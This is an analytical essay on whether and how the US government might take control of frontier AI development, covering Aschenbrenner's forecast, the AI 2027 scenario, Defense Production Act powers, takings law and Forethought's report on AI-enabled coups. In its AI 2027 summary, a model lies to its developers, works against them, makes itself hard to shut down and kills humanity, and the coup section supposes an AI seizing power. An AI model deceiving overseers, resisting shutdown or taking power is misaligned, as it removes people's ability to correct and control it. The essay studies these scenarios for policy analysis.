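In *The Project*, a chapter of his book-length essay Situational Awareness (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expects "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence by 2030. He also thinks such a project is the only sane option, but he presents his main claim as a prediction. His account has five steps, and each needs a separate premise.

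| Step | His date | What has to be true | Record by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves in startling jumps | 2025–26 | More computing power keeps producing better models | Mostly came true |
| Officials take alarm | 2026–27 | They come to see AI as a decisive weapon | Mixed |
| China steals key research, and Washington finds out | Theft by mid-2026 | Companies can't keep out a determined state | No scandal large enough to force a project |
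| The leading companies merge "voluntarily" | 2027–28 | Rival executives prefer a place in a state project to independence | No merger |
| The merged project works under state direction | Late 2026 to 2028 | Congress pays, and researchers agree to work in secure sites | No such project |

The first step has held up best. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. But when Aschenbrenner wrote, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 60% on a graduate-level science test, and he expected models to master it within a generation or two. By May 2026 a Google model had reached 94%, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a review of his predictions.

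The evidence on whether officials are alarmed about AI is mixed. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which put the national laboratories to work on AI for science, in language borrowed from the Manhattan Project. But his administration also scrapped one set of limits on chip exports and then allowed sales of more powerful chips to China. Officials who saw AI as a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let their chief rival buy the chips needed to build it. Officials may since have changed their minds. By July 2026, when disputes between Washington and the AI companies were under way, Axios' *First look* (2026) described the administration as having just come around to the idea of AI safety.

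Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, which means by June 2026. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can fully check this, because a successful theft may stay secret. Dubach argues that Chinese companies kept up by learning from published papers and reverse engineering instead. Discovery matters more to the forecast than the theft itself, because an undetected theft can't alarm Congress, and Aschenbrenner expects the exposure of Chinese infiltration to be a likely trigger for the project.

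The last two steps have not happened, but their deadlines run to 2028. Dubach overstates Aschenbrenner's prediction by calling it full nationalization. Aschenbrenner writes that the project need not be nationalized, and compares it to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. One version is a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers. On this reading, Anthropic's $200 million defence contract could count as a small beginning, but then almost any large contract might count as "some form" of government project. The more specific predictions are easier to check: a merger of the leading companies, trillions of dollars from Congress, and a few hundred researchers moved to a secure location.

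Aschenbrenner uses the Covid pandemic to explain how a slow government could act so fast. Officials dismissed the danger in February 2020, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. But the pandemic was visibly killing people, and no company stood to lose its business if the government fought the virus. His other precedent, the atomic bomb, took longer. Einstein wrote to the president about it in 1939, Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941. If the government became alarmed about AI in early 2027 and again needed about two years, the project would start in 2029. In Situational Awareness, AI is already rapidly improving itself by then.

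Aschenbrenner thinks that once the initial danger has passed, the companies will build civilian businesses on the technology, as Boeing used its work on military bombers to develop the 707 airliner. The state would control training and military use, while the companies' investors could still earn large profits. Aschenbrenner has a stake in the outcome because he runs an investment fund. Dubach notes that some of the policies Aschenbrenner favours would raise the value of the kinds of investments he has described.

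### How a company and the White House share power in AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each of its models, Agent-1 to Agent-4, to speed up work on the next.

In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, the leading system. The few people who know its full abilities include several dozen US officials, as well as Chinese spies. In February the company briefs the National Security Council and the Defense Department, because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop the company. A White House memo lists options up to full nationalization, but the technology executives who advise the president persuade him to wait. China then steals the model.

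| Month in 2027 | Speed of OpenBrain's algorithm research | What the government does | What OpenBrain decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3 times the speed without AI | Tightens security terms in its contract, then sends its own security staff | Training, release and use |
| May | Between 4 and 10 times | Requires security clearances for people who work on the models | Training, release and use |
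| June | 10 times | Takes no new powers | Training, release and use |
| August | 25 times | Wiretaps employees and plans how to give rivals' data centres to OpenBrain | Training, release and use, under tighter security |
| October | At least 50 times | Joins company leaders on a committee that manages the project | Shares the main decisions |

The tenfold speed-up in June roughly matches the workshop's threshold, AIR-10. By then the government has a contract and its own people guarding the model, but it can't decide when training starts or stops. AI 2027 therefore does not describe a government-led project by the workshop's definition, even though officials play a central part in the story. It belongs with the 66% of futures in which the government does not meet both conditions.

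Most of the government also knows little about OpenBrain's work for much of 2027. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain defines deployment as release to customers, so it doesn't have to share models it uses only internally. Congress and the American public first hear of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo suggesting that the model is working against OpenBrain. The scandal helps persuade the White House to set up the joint committee.

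The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but gives up after employees protest. This is one of the less convincing moments in AI 2027, because most of those employees stopped being useful to the research in June, and by September the rest can barely follow it. A strike would hurt the company far less than it would today, although a public protest could still embarrass a president.

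### The two endings

The committee must decide whether to stop using Agent-4, and the story has a different ending for each choice. In the race ending, as AI 2027's summary describes it, OpenBrain keeps using it. The government deploys the AI throughout the military and policymakers' offices, and comes to depend on it so heavily that a shutdown becomes very unlikely. Once the AI has enough robots, it releases a bioweapon that kills everyone.

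In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to pause. Researchers then catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build successors that obey people. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president uses an emergency production law to close five rival companies' AGI projects and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. The rivals' leaders agree because they get a place in the project.

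At this point in the scenario, a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, controls the AI. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets the AI's goals. Every member can read the others' conversations with the AI, to guard against plots by insiders. Before the 2028 election, the committee gives both parties equal help from the AI. When voters ask who controls it, the vice president mentions a group of experts, and his opponent replies that Congress should control it.

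In AI 2027, some investors become trillionaires, but even the richest rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview page, describes the result as an irreversible concentration of power, but the original text leaves open whether this circle keeps its power. A divided committee might surrender control to Congress, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors call both futures plausible.

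In AI 2027, the same joint committee takes charge before the scenario splits into two endings. One leads to extinction and the other to rule by the committee, depending on whether the AI can be made to obey, not on the committee's formal powers. Kokotajlo's group wrote the extinction ending, called the race ending, first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. Citing AI 2027 as a prediction that a joint committee will rule therefore means citing the ending the group found less plausible.

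### Later dates and a different plan

The story's writers were less confident in the date than its title suggests. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. Eli Lifland, one of the five writers, had a median of 2030 for a "superhuman coder", which appears in the story in March 2027. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland's median for AGI then moved from about 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, and to 2035 that November.

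In 2026 the estimates moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI that a company would rather keep using for software engineering than keep any of its human software engineers. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put real progress at about 70–90% of the speed in AI 2027. Scott Alexander, who helped to write AI 2027, credits it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026.

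A modest delay could greatly affect who has control, because elections happen on fixed dates. The joint committee forms 30 months after the story's publication. If events ran at 70–90% of the predicted speed throughout, it would form between January and November 2028. Superintelligence, which arrives in April 2028 in the slowdown ending, would come between August 2028 and July 2029. The president who set up the committee might then leave office before the committee's power became decisive.

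Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published another scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026, as a proposal rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies in several countries continue to develop AI slowly under a verified agreement and disclose nearly everything except their model weights. The two governments would therefore control the pace of training without merging the companies into one project. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending a good policy even to an audience that would probably not listen.

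### What a secure state project would need

Aschenbrenner's strongest argument for a government project is security, since he doubts that any private company could withstand all-out Chinese espionage. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) examined what a state project would need in order to be more secure. Over a year they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, former intelligence operatives and data-centre builders, and found serious weaknesses that a government would inherit if it just merged the existing companies.

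American data centres rely on Chinese-made components that could contain hidden means of surveillance or sabotage, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Moving this production to the United States would take years. A large fraction of researchers at the leading American companies are Chinese nationals, and the Chinese government is known to put pressure on people with family or financial ties to China. Strict vetting might keep out some spies, but it would also remove many researchers whom a government project needs. In AI 2027, losing them does little harm because AI already does most of the work. The loss would do much more harm to a project that started earlier, as Aschenbrenner would prefer.

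Timing is a worse problem. Harris and Harris expect officials to recognise the need for a project suddenly, and the spending is hard to justify until they are alarmed. By then, however, it may be too late to build secure facilities. This is a serious difficulty for a forecast modelled on Covid, because Congress can approve money in weeks but a data centre free of suspect parts takes longer to build.

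Their evidence on theft is harder to assess. They say China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI companies, but they rely partly on anonymous insiders and have blacked out some of the text. Some cases are public, including that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets. Their agreement with Aschenbrenner is weaker support than an independent investigation would be, because they take his essay as one of their starting points and many of their interviewees come from the same small circle of AI researchers and security officials. They leave open whether the government should nationalize the companies or hire them as contractors.

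*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the government has already centralized development and proposes ways to make the project safer. It takes no position on how likely this is. Under its main proposal, Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over important steps, such as training a new model or giving an existing one more freedom to act. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the project would have to make a positive case that it was safe to continue.

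Such a board would need to hear about dangers quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system that US agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with their managers could also raise a formal dissent anonymously through a representative.

All three projects would be at least partly state-run, but they would give decisions to different people. Aschenbrenner raises the case of safety tests that give ambiguous results, after which someone proposes delaying the next training run by three months. He wants a clear chain of command, like the one for nuclear weapons, to decide. In AI 2027, a committee of executives and officials would vote on it. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, technical experts could refuse permission for the run even if the project's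 leaders wanted to go ahead. A president would therefore have much more control under Aschenbrenner's plan than under Hastings-Woodhouse's.

### Futures without a takeover

RAND published four scenarios in November 2023, and the US government takes over AI in only one of them. In another, American companies keep their lead with little regulation, and officials buy what they need. In a third, Chinese organisations surprise the world with a breakthrough. In the last, governments and companies around the world fund a joint consortium. RAND used the scenarios to prompt discussions with technologists, policymakers and scholars, who thought a major Chinese breakthrough highly unlikely.

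*The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each. It sorts the scenarios by how fast AI improves and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop it. In one called Big AI, deepfake scandals lead the United States to restrict openly published models, while investors demand closed systems. Both changes benefit a few large companies. In the darker ending, "silicon blackmail", these companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. Regulation makes the companies stronger in this scenario, a possibility Aschenbrenner leaves out when he presents a choice between start-ups and the state.

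In another CFG scenario, called Plateau, progress slows by late 2026 for lack of good data. The speed estimate from Kokotajlo's team suggests that this has not happened. One of the scenario's endings still shows how governments could gain power over one form of model release without running a project or owning a company. Criminals use openly published AI agents to launch a wave of cyberattacks, and the United States, the European Union and China then ban the open publication of models trained with more than a set amount of computing.

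Simulation games can test such stories by giving the company and the government to different players, who may not act as a writer would like. In writing AI 2027, Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which they say forced them to be concrete. But they use the exercises as background and do not report how often each side ended up in control. That count would be useful, although it would only show how players think a president or chief executive would behave.

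### Why a likely chain makes an unlikely story

Each of Aschenbrenner's five steps seems reasonable if the previous one has happened. But a reader who gives each step an 80% chance should give the full scenario only a 33% chance, and at 70% a step the chance falls to 17%. For the full scenario to be 80% likely, each step would need a chance of nearly 96%.

The 80% figures are invented for illustration, so the 33% is close to the workshop's 34% only by coincidence. The 33% is also the probability of only one route to a government project. Suppose that if China steals nothing, or nobody notices the theft, a frightening demonstration of AI hacking still gives the companies a 50% chance of merging. If the other figures stay the same, the chance of a government project rises to 38%, while the chance of the route with the theft remains 33%. Critics who treat one failed link as the end of the forecast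 overlook these other routes. Dubach, for example, compares the argument to an electrical circuit that stops working when any one part fails.

The chance of each step must also be conditional on the steps before it. The same shock might alarm officials, expose a theft and push executives to cooperate, making the later steps much more likely. Multiplying separate estimates would then give too low a number. Even so, each specific detail lowers a story's chances, and Lifland accepts this about his own work. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goal the AI has in the story, and adds that any single answer will be unlikely.

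Kokotajlo's group gives two main reasons in AI 2027 for writing a scenario. Working out the whole picture exposed questions they had not considered, and concrete predictions let others check years later who was right. They compare the exercise to the US military's war games over Taiwan, which are worth playing even though no game will match a real war. In an interview quoted by Dubach, Aschenbrenner similarly says he tells the "modal story", the single most likely version, because he thinks it is important to be concrete.

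The first reason is the stronger one. Anyone writing a scenario month by month has to decide whether officials will know about a model that a company never releases, while a forecaster can estimate the chance of a government project without considering that question. AI 2027 also shows how a government could wait too long despite regular briefings, because each new model seems manageable until the next one arrives.

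The second reason depends on what someone is trying to predict. Dubach finds that stories with specific dates are much better at forecasting computing power and energy use than political coalitions. Kokotajlo's record partly supports the method even in politics. In a scenario from August 2021, he correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips, $100 million training runs and two technical advances in how models reason. He also got many things wrong, by his own group's account, and one successful political prediction is too little evidence to judge the method by.

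Another problem with stories about governments is that officials may read them and change what they do. Vice President Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios. Its writers deny that they were trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and they say in AI 2027 that they hope the events it describes do not happen. If a White House secured the leading companies early because of the stolen model in the story, the forecast would be wrong partly because officials had acted on it.

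## Legal and policy analysis: state control without state ownership

Legal and policy analysts examine what each of a government's existing powers would let officials do to an AI company, whereas scenario writers can give a president any powers the plot requires. In *Soft Nationalization*, the best-known analysis of this kind, Cheng and Katzke argue that the United States will gain control of AI step by step rather than through a new Manhattan Project.

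They give three reasons why Washington would avoid taking ownership. First, American policymakers have believed since the 1980s that private competition produces more innovation. Second, the companies are enormous. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories were closely integrated with the rest of their business. Third, the government can meet most of its security concerns more cheaply through rules. The third reason is the strongest, since it would still hold if officials became frightened.

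Cheng and Katzke expect the US government to add controls after each new security scare, and they give three hypothetical scenarios. In 2027, foreign rivals hire away top researchers, so the government restricts where researchers may work and stations officials inside the laboratories. In 2029, Chinese drone swarms alarm the Pentagon, and the government takes seats on company boards. In 2035, a biotech start-up's AI can design viruses that target ethnic groups, and the government buys the whole company. The start-up is the only company the government nationalizes in these scenarios, and it would be far easier to buy than Google's AI laboratory, which would have to be separated from the rest of Google.

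### Thirteen groups of measures

The table lists all thirteen groups. The last column shows which of four decisions each group affects: starting training, stopping it, release and use. Cheng and Katzke do not sort the groups this way, so the column is an inference from what each measure would let officials do.

| Measures | Mild version | Strong version | Decisions the strong version reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
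| Oversight | Monitoring data | Permanent officials inside the company | None directly |
| Management | Advisers | Government choice of executives | All four |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merger of key teams into a federal agency | All four |
| Development limits | Reports on large training runs | Ban above a set size | Starting and stopping training |
| Customer limits | Lists of major customers | Government as sole distributor | Release and use |
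| Use limits | Reports of misuse | Government as sole distributor | Release and use |
| Computing limits | Register of chips | State ownership of large clusters | Training, and use that needs those clusters |
| Personnel rules | Security clearances | Conscription of researchers | Training of later models |
| Research controls | Secrecy rules | State ownership of inventions | Release and use |
| Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Government audits | None directly |
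| Containment | Isolated testing | Federal off switch | Use |
| Shareholding | Stake of 10–25% | Full buyout | All four |
| Profit rules | Limits on moving profits abroad | Cap on investors' returns | None |

Most of these soft nationalization measures let officials forbid or delay what a company does, but give them much less power to direct its work. To order a training run or assign a model to a particular task, a government needs to choose the executives, absorb the staff, hold a majority of the votes or compel the company by law.

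### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The main American law for compelling companies is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving parts. Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritize government contracts. Title III pays for new production capacity, and Title VII contains general provisions.

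Two administrations have used the Defense Production Act very differently with AI companies. President Biden used the information-gathering power in Title VII to demand reports on training and safety tests. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concludes that Hegseth probably meant Title I, which is far more coercive. Both administrations had both powers, so no one could have predicted this difference from legal analysis, which can only establish what is lawful and available.

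The government's power under Title I depends on what it demands. The law clearly allows officials to get the ordinary version of Claude ahead of other customers. Agencies regularly use this priority power, including for software.

Both the government and Anthropic would have a case if the government demanded Claude without Anthropic's limits on use. The government can argue that it is asking for the same model on different terms, and that Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic can reply that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government,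 although presidents have barely used it since the Korean War.

The government's case is weaker if it wants Anthropic to retrain Claude. A retrained model looks more like a new product, and courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers from an ambiguous law. Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining violates its freedom of speech, a question no court has settled. In a similar dispute, a federal magistrate judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, but the government was relying on a law that, unlike the DPA, includes no power to compel production.

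The act thus gives the government its strongest powers over the use of AI and weaker ones over training. Its power over release is even harder to judge. A president might try to keep a model from the public by allocating it to the government, but would first have to find that it was "scarce and critical", according to the Congressional Research Service. A file that anyone can copy is a poor fit for that description, though the chips needed to run it may well be scarce.

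A threat can work even if the law behind it is doubtful. Disobeying a DPA order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order. Washington can also use its position as a customer to punish a company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* identifies a procurement law that lets the Pentagon exclude a firm from some security contracts without notice and with very limited court review. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, possibly under this law. Rozenshtein points out that this label fits badly with the DPA threat, which was based on the assumption that Anthropic's technology was essential to national defence.

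The DPA is also temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, and it lapsed briefly in late 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of a stopgap funding law, would move the next expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* that the funding law took effect on 2 September. If the final text kept the DPA clause, Congress must renew the DPA again by 11 December.

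A pending House bill would renew the Defense Production Act for five years but limit Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee approved it 41–0 in April. The bill may not restrict presidents much, because they declare national emergencies themselves.

### Who may seize a company, and at what price

The original DPA also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Because of a 1952 Supreme Court ruling, a president who wanted to seize an AI company today would have to find another law or ask Congress for one.

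In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so. The requisition power in the Defense Production Act was still in force, but the government had not followed the Act's procedure, calling it too cumbersome for the crisis. In a separate opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president defies its will.

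*Youngstown* restrains presidents much more than it restrains the state as a whole. Congress authorised Wilson's takeover of the telephones in 1918, and it could pass a similar law for AI. Delay also limits the protection a court can give. A judge may suspend an order within days, but the company might have to wait eight weeks, as the steelmakers did for their final ruling. In that time, a president holding an AIR-10 system could direct algorithm research that would have taken about a year and a half at the old pace.

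Even if a law let the government take an AI company's property for public use, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay just compensation, which courts usually measure by market value. This applies to temporary takeovers too. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government compensate the owner of a mine it had run during the Second World War. The clause can also cover trade secrets, as the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), so it probably protects a model's weights. It is less clear what the government would owe for copying weights, since the company would keep its own copy.

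Regulating AI companies costs the government much less than buying them. To decide whether a rule requires compensation, courts consider how much it harms the owner financially, how much it interferes with the expectations behind the investment, and what kind of action the government took. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* suggests that licensing or limits on computing could require compensation if they made private AI development unviable. A company that had to delay one model while still selling others would have a much weaker claim. Buying a company worth $1 trillion could cost the government $1 trillion, while lawfully ordering it to delay its next release might cost nothing. This difference in cost is a better reason to expect soft nationalization than American faith in free markets, because it doesn't depend on who is president.

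A former employee of a frontier laboratory, jhallard (2026), doubts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the details of current law matter much, because a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite the rules. This argument holds for the DPA, which Congress has to renew every few years anyway, but it is weaker for the Takings Clause, which Congress can't repeal by ordinary legislation.

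### Purchase and rescue

A government can also become an owner without seizing anything, by buying shares from willing sellers or rescuing a company that has no other options.

Buying a majority stake would be very expensive for a government. Half of a company worth $1 trillion costs $500 billion at the market price, while the Defense Department requested $30.4 billion for all its DPA programmes for 2027. A golden share, which carries a veto over certain decisions, is far cheaper. The Trump administration has used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A similar share in an AI company could let the government veto the training or release of models. However, Congress may restrict such deals. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that a Senate defence panel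 wants limits on the Pentagon's investments and a board to oversee them.

There are more precedents for the government taking control of a company to rescue it. Cheng and Katzke's examples of companies with government-appointed directors or majority government ownership were all in financial trouble: the railroad Conrail in 1976, the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, and General Motors in 2009.

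In August 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders published *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They doubt that the two companies can stay profitable, because frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source developers give away models only a few months behind. If investors gave up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders would turn their research arms into something like national laboratories under Congress and their computing operations into regulated utilities, like water or electricity suppliers. Executives and investors would get no golden parachutes, and pay would follow civil-service scales.

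Compensation would be a small problem in a rescue, because the shares would be worth little. But the government would also gain less. If free models had destroyed the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic, the government would control only those two companies, while other developers would have nearly equivalent systems. Many of the best researchers might also leave rather than accept civil-service pay. Readers of Schneier's blog objected that private investors would buy what was left without public money. Schneier and Sanders do not say when such a collapse might come. In June 2026, two months before their essay, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed to sell shares to the public amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations.

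### The case against government control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes outright government ownership and public stakes. He thinks competition shows which ideas work, and that officials who owned part of the industry would end up choosing the winners. A licensing system might have kept out some of today's leading AI firms, which were unknown to the public only a few years ago. Thierer also fears for free speech, because officials with a stake in an AI company could put pressure on what its models produce, much as the head of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

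Schneier and Sanders reject Thierer's view of the market, though they do not address him directly. They argue that commercial incentives have already drawn OpenAI and Anthropic away from their founding missions, while public institutions have produced major advances in spaceflight and nuclear power. A separate safety objection is that firms in a market learn by trial and error, which works badly if a single failure could be catastrophic.

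Thierer's point about regulatory capture bears most directly on who would hold power. The economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the agency that set American airline routes and fares in the late 1970s, concluded that the agency protected the airlines so thoroughly that it had to be abolished. If AI companies captured their regulator, a licensing office might formally control every release while the companies told it what to approve. The government's 1918 takeover of the telephone system came close to this, since AT&T's managers kept running the network.

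The essay is less useful for predicting what Washington will do. Thierer quotes David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, warning that nationalization would speed up a fusion of companies and government. But Thierer also reports that the same administration took stakes or golden shares in a dozen companies within a year.

### When Washington or Beijing might go further

A 2026 essay in the Cairo Review forecasts, as Cheng and Katzke do, that the United States will probably move in stages, from visibility to conditional permission and then to operational integration. It places the country early in this sequence because the executive order of June 2026 made government testing before release voluntary. Outright nationalization would become a serious option only after a crisis, or if the earlier stages failed to satisfy the government.

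The essay names four triggers for harder measures. One is a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer calls it unsafe to release. Officials might also act if they learned too late about a major training run, if the armed forces came to depend on a model, or if China made a breakthrough. The essay treats Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public because of its hacking ability, as an early version of the capability trigger. Washington's response has included the voluntary testing scheme and a temporary restriction on a related model, Fable 5, but no change of ownership. The triggers are a reasonable list of things to watch, but the essay gives no probabilities or precise thresholds, so it is unclear how serious an event would have to be to prompt harder measures.

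China has more power over its companies and, in the author's view, less reason to own them. The author calls its approach state steering, in which private firms build the models while the state influences what they build and how people use it. Officials can work through Communist Party channels, security reviews and data rules. State-owned companies are building large computing platforms, and the current five-year plan calls for the government to buy computing services, for model evaluation and for national monitoring. Among the four decisions, Beijing has a say over release through model registration, affects training by allocating computing, and influences use through procurement.

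Beijing holds back from ownership because it wants AI throughout the economy, which depends on competing firms, talented engineers and open research. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private companies. The essay identifies five situations that could change this calculation:

- a company becomes indispensable but resists guidance
- a model causes a serious safety or political incident
- war or sanctions threaten, for instance over Taiwan
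- American laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms with other priorities
- Chinese laboratories escape supervision by using foreign computing or capital.

Even then, the author expects tighter licensing and compulsory government access before any formal seizure.

This account relies mostly on official documents, which show the policies Beijing is willing to publish but are weaker evidence of how it would behave in an emergency. The essay also warns that each country may mistake the other's soft measures for militarization and respond with harder ones. Some Chinese analysts already read the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security.

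### How states could lose the ability to restrain AI

Cheng, Katzke and the Cairo Review all assume that governments can tighten control when they feel the need. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that they may wait too long. He asks whether governments that decided advanced AI was too dangerous could still stop work on it. He lists fifteen developments that would make this harder and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse.

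His model of restraint is a ban on training runs above a set amount of computing. Governments would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and let rival states check compliance. This is feasible today because a few factories make almost all advanced chips, and most of those chips are in relatively few large data centres.

The arrangement could fail in four ways. Governments might lose track of the hardware because people smuggle chips or states hide them at military sites. The computing limit might stop working as developers learn to train models with fewer chips or across many small sites. Somebody might build a dangerous model before the ban, and other states could never be sure that every copy was gone, because a model that takes 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful. Finally, politics might prevent a ban because voters depend on AI, companies lobby against restraint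 or rival states refuse inspections.

Better algorithms are the hardest of these problems to contain. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips to train today, and inspectors can't reliably find groups of 100 or fewer. If the training time and type of chip stay the same, the model could escape detection once the requirement had fallen to 100 chips, which would take a little over six years at the slowest rate and about twenty months at the fastest.

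Barnett's argument is compatible with much of *Soft Nationalization*, because the US government could hold a veto over every OpenAI release and still be unable to prevent an unknown group abroad from training a similar model. The two analyses conflict mainly over timing. In reply to a reader, a *Soft Nationalization* co-author suggested that policymakers might take three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers. Even at the slowest rate Barnett cites, the computing power needed for a given model would fall 27-fold in three years and 243-fold in five.

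Starting soft nationalization early could keep Barnett's option open. He recommends registering chips, making developers report dangerous abilities and keeping chip production concentrated. Cheng and Katzke list the first two among their milder measures. Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and his standard is demanding because it requires restraint that works worldwide and that rivals can verify. A government that only wanted to slow the few frontier companies would keep that power longer, because it would still know where their largest data centres were.

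## Threat analysis: how company leaders or officials could seize power

Laws on licensing, procurement and compensation restrain a president or chief executive only if other people enforce them. Anyone who wants to rule in defiance of the courts needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, that AI could remove this need. The report does not claim that anyone is planning such a coup or that one will probably happen.

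All rulers so far, even dictators, have depended on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy running. These people hold some power because they can refuse. In the 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of officers who seized power in Ghana and later gave it up because so many people disliked how they governed. If AI could do all these jobs, a ruler could replace anyone who refused to cooperate, and eventually even the allies who had helped with the coup.

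The AI would have to be very capable. Forethought considers systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people, running public services and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. This is a much higher threshold than AIR-10, although AI that speeds up its own development might gain these abilities soon after reaching AIR-10. A leader who wrongly believed that an AI was loyal could still use it in a coup, and the AI might then take power for itself.

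Coups need little force. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. To explain this, Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince the army that everyone else has already accepted them, often by capturing a radio station and announcing victory. An automated army could be vulnerable in a similar way. Davidson thinks controlling 10% of its AI systems might be enough to seize power if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

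Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Davidson is more worried about elected leaders removing the checks on their power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela. Forethought identifies three ways AI could make either kind of coup easier.

### AI that obeys the person in charge

A leader could replace human staff with AI that puts the leader's orders above the law and the institution's rules. This could happen openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the military rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival power. The head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

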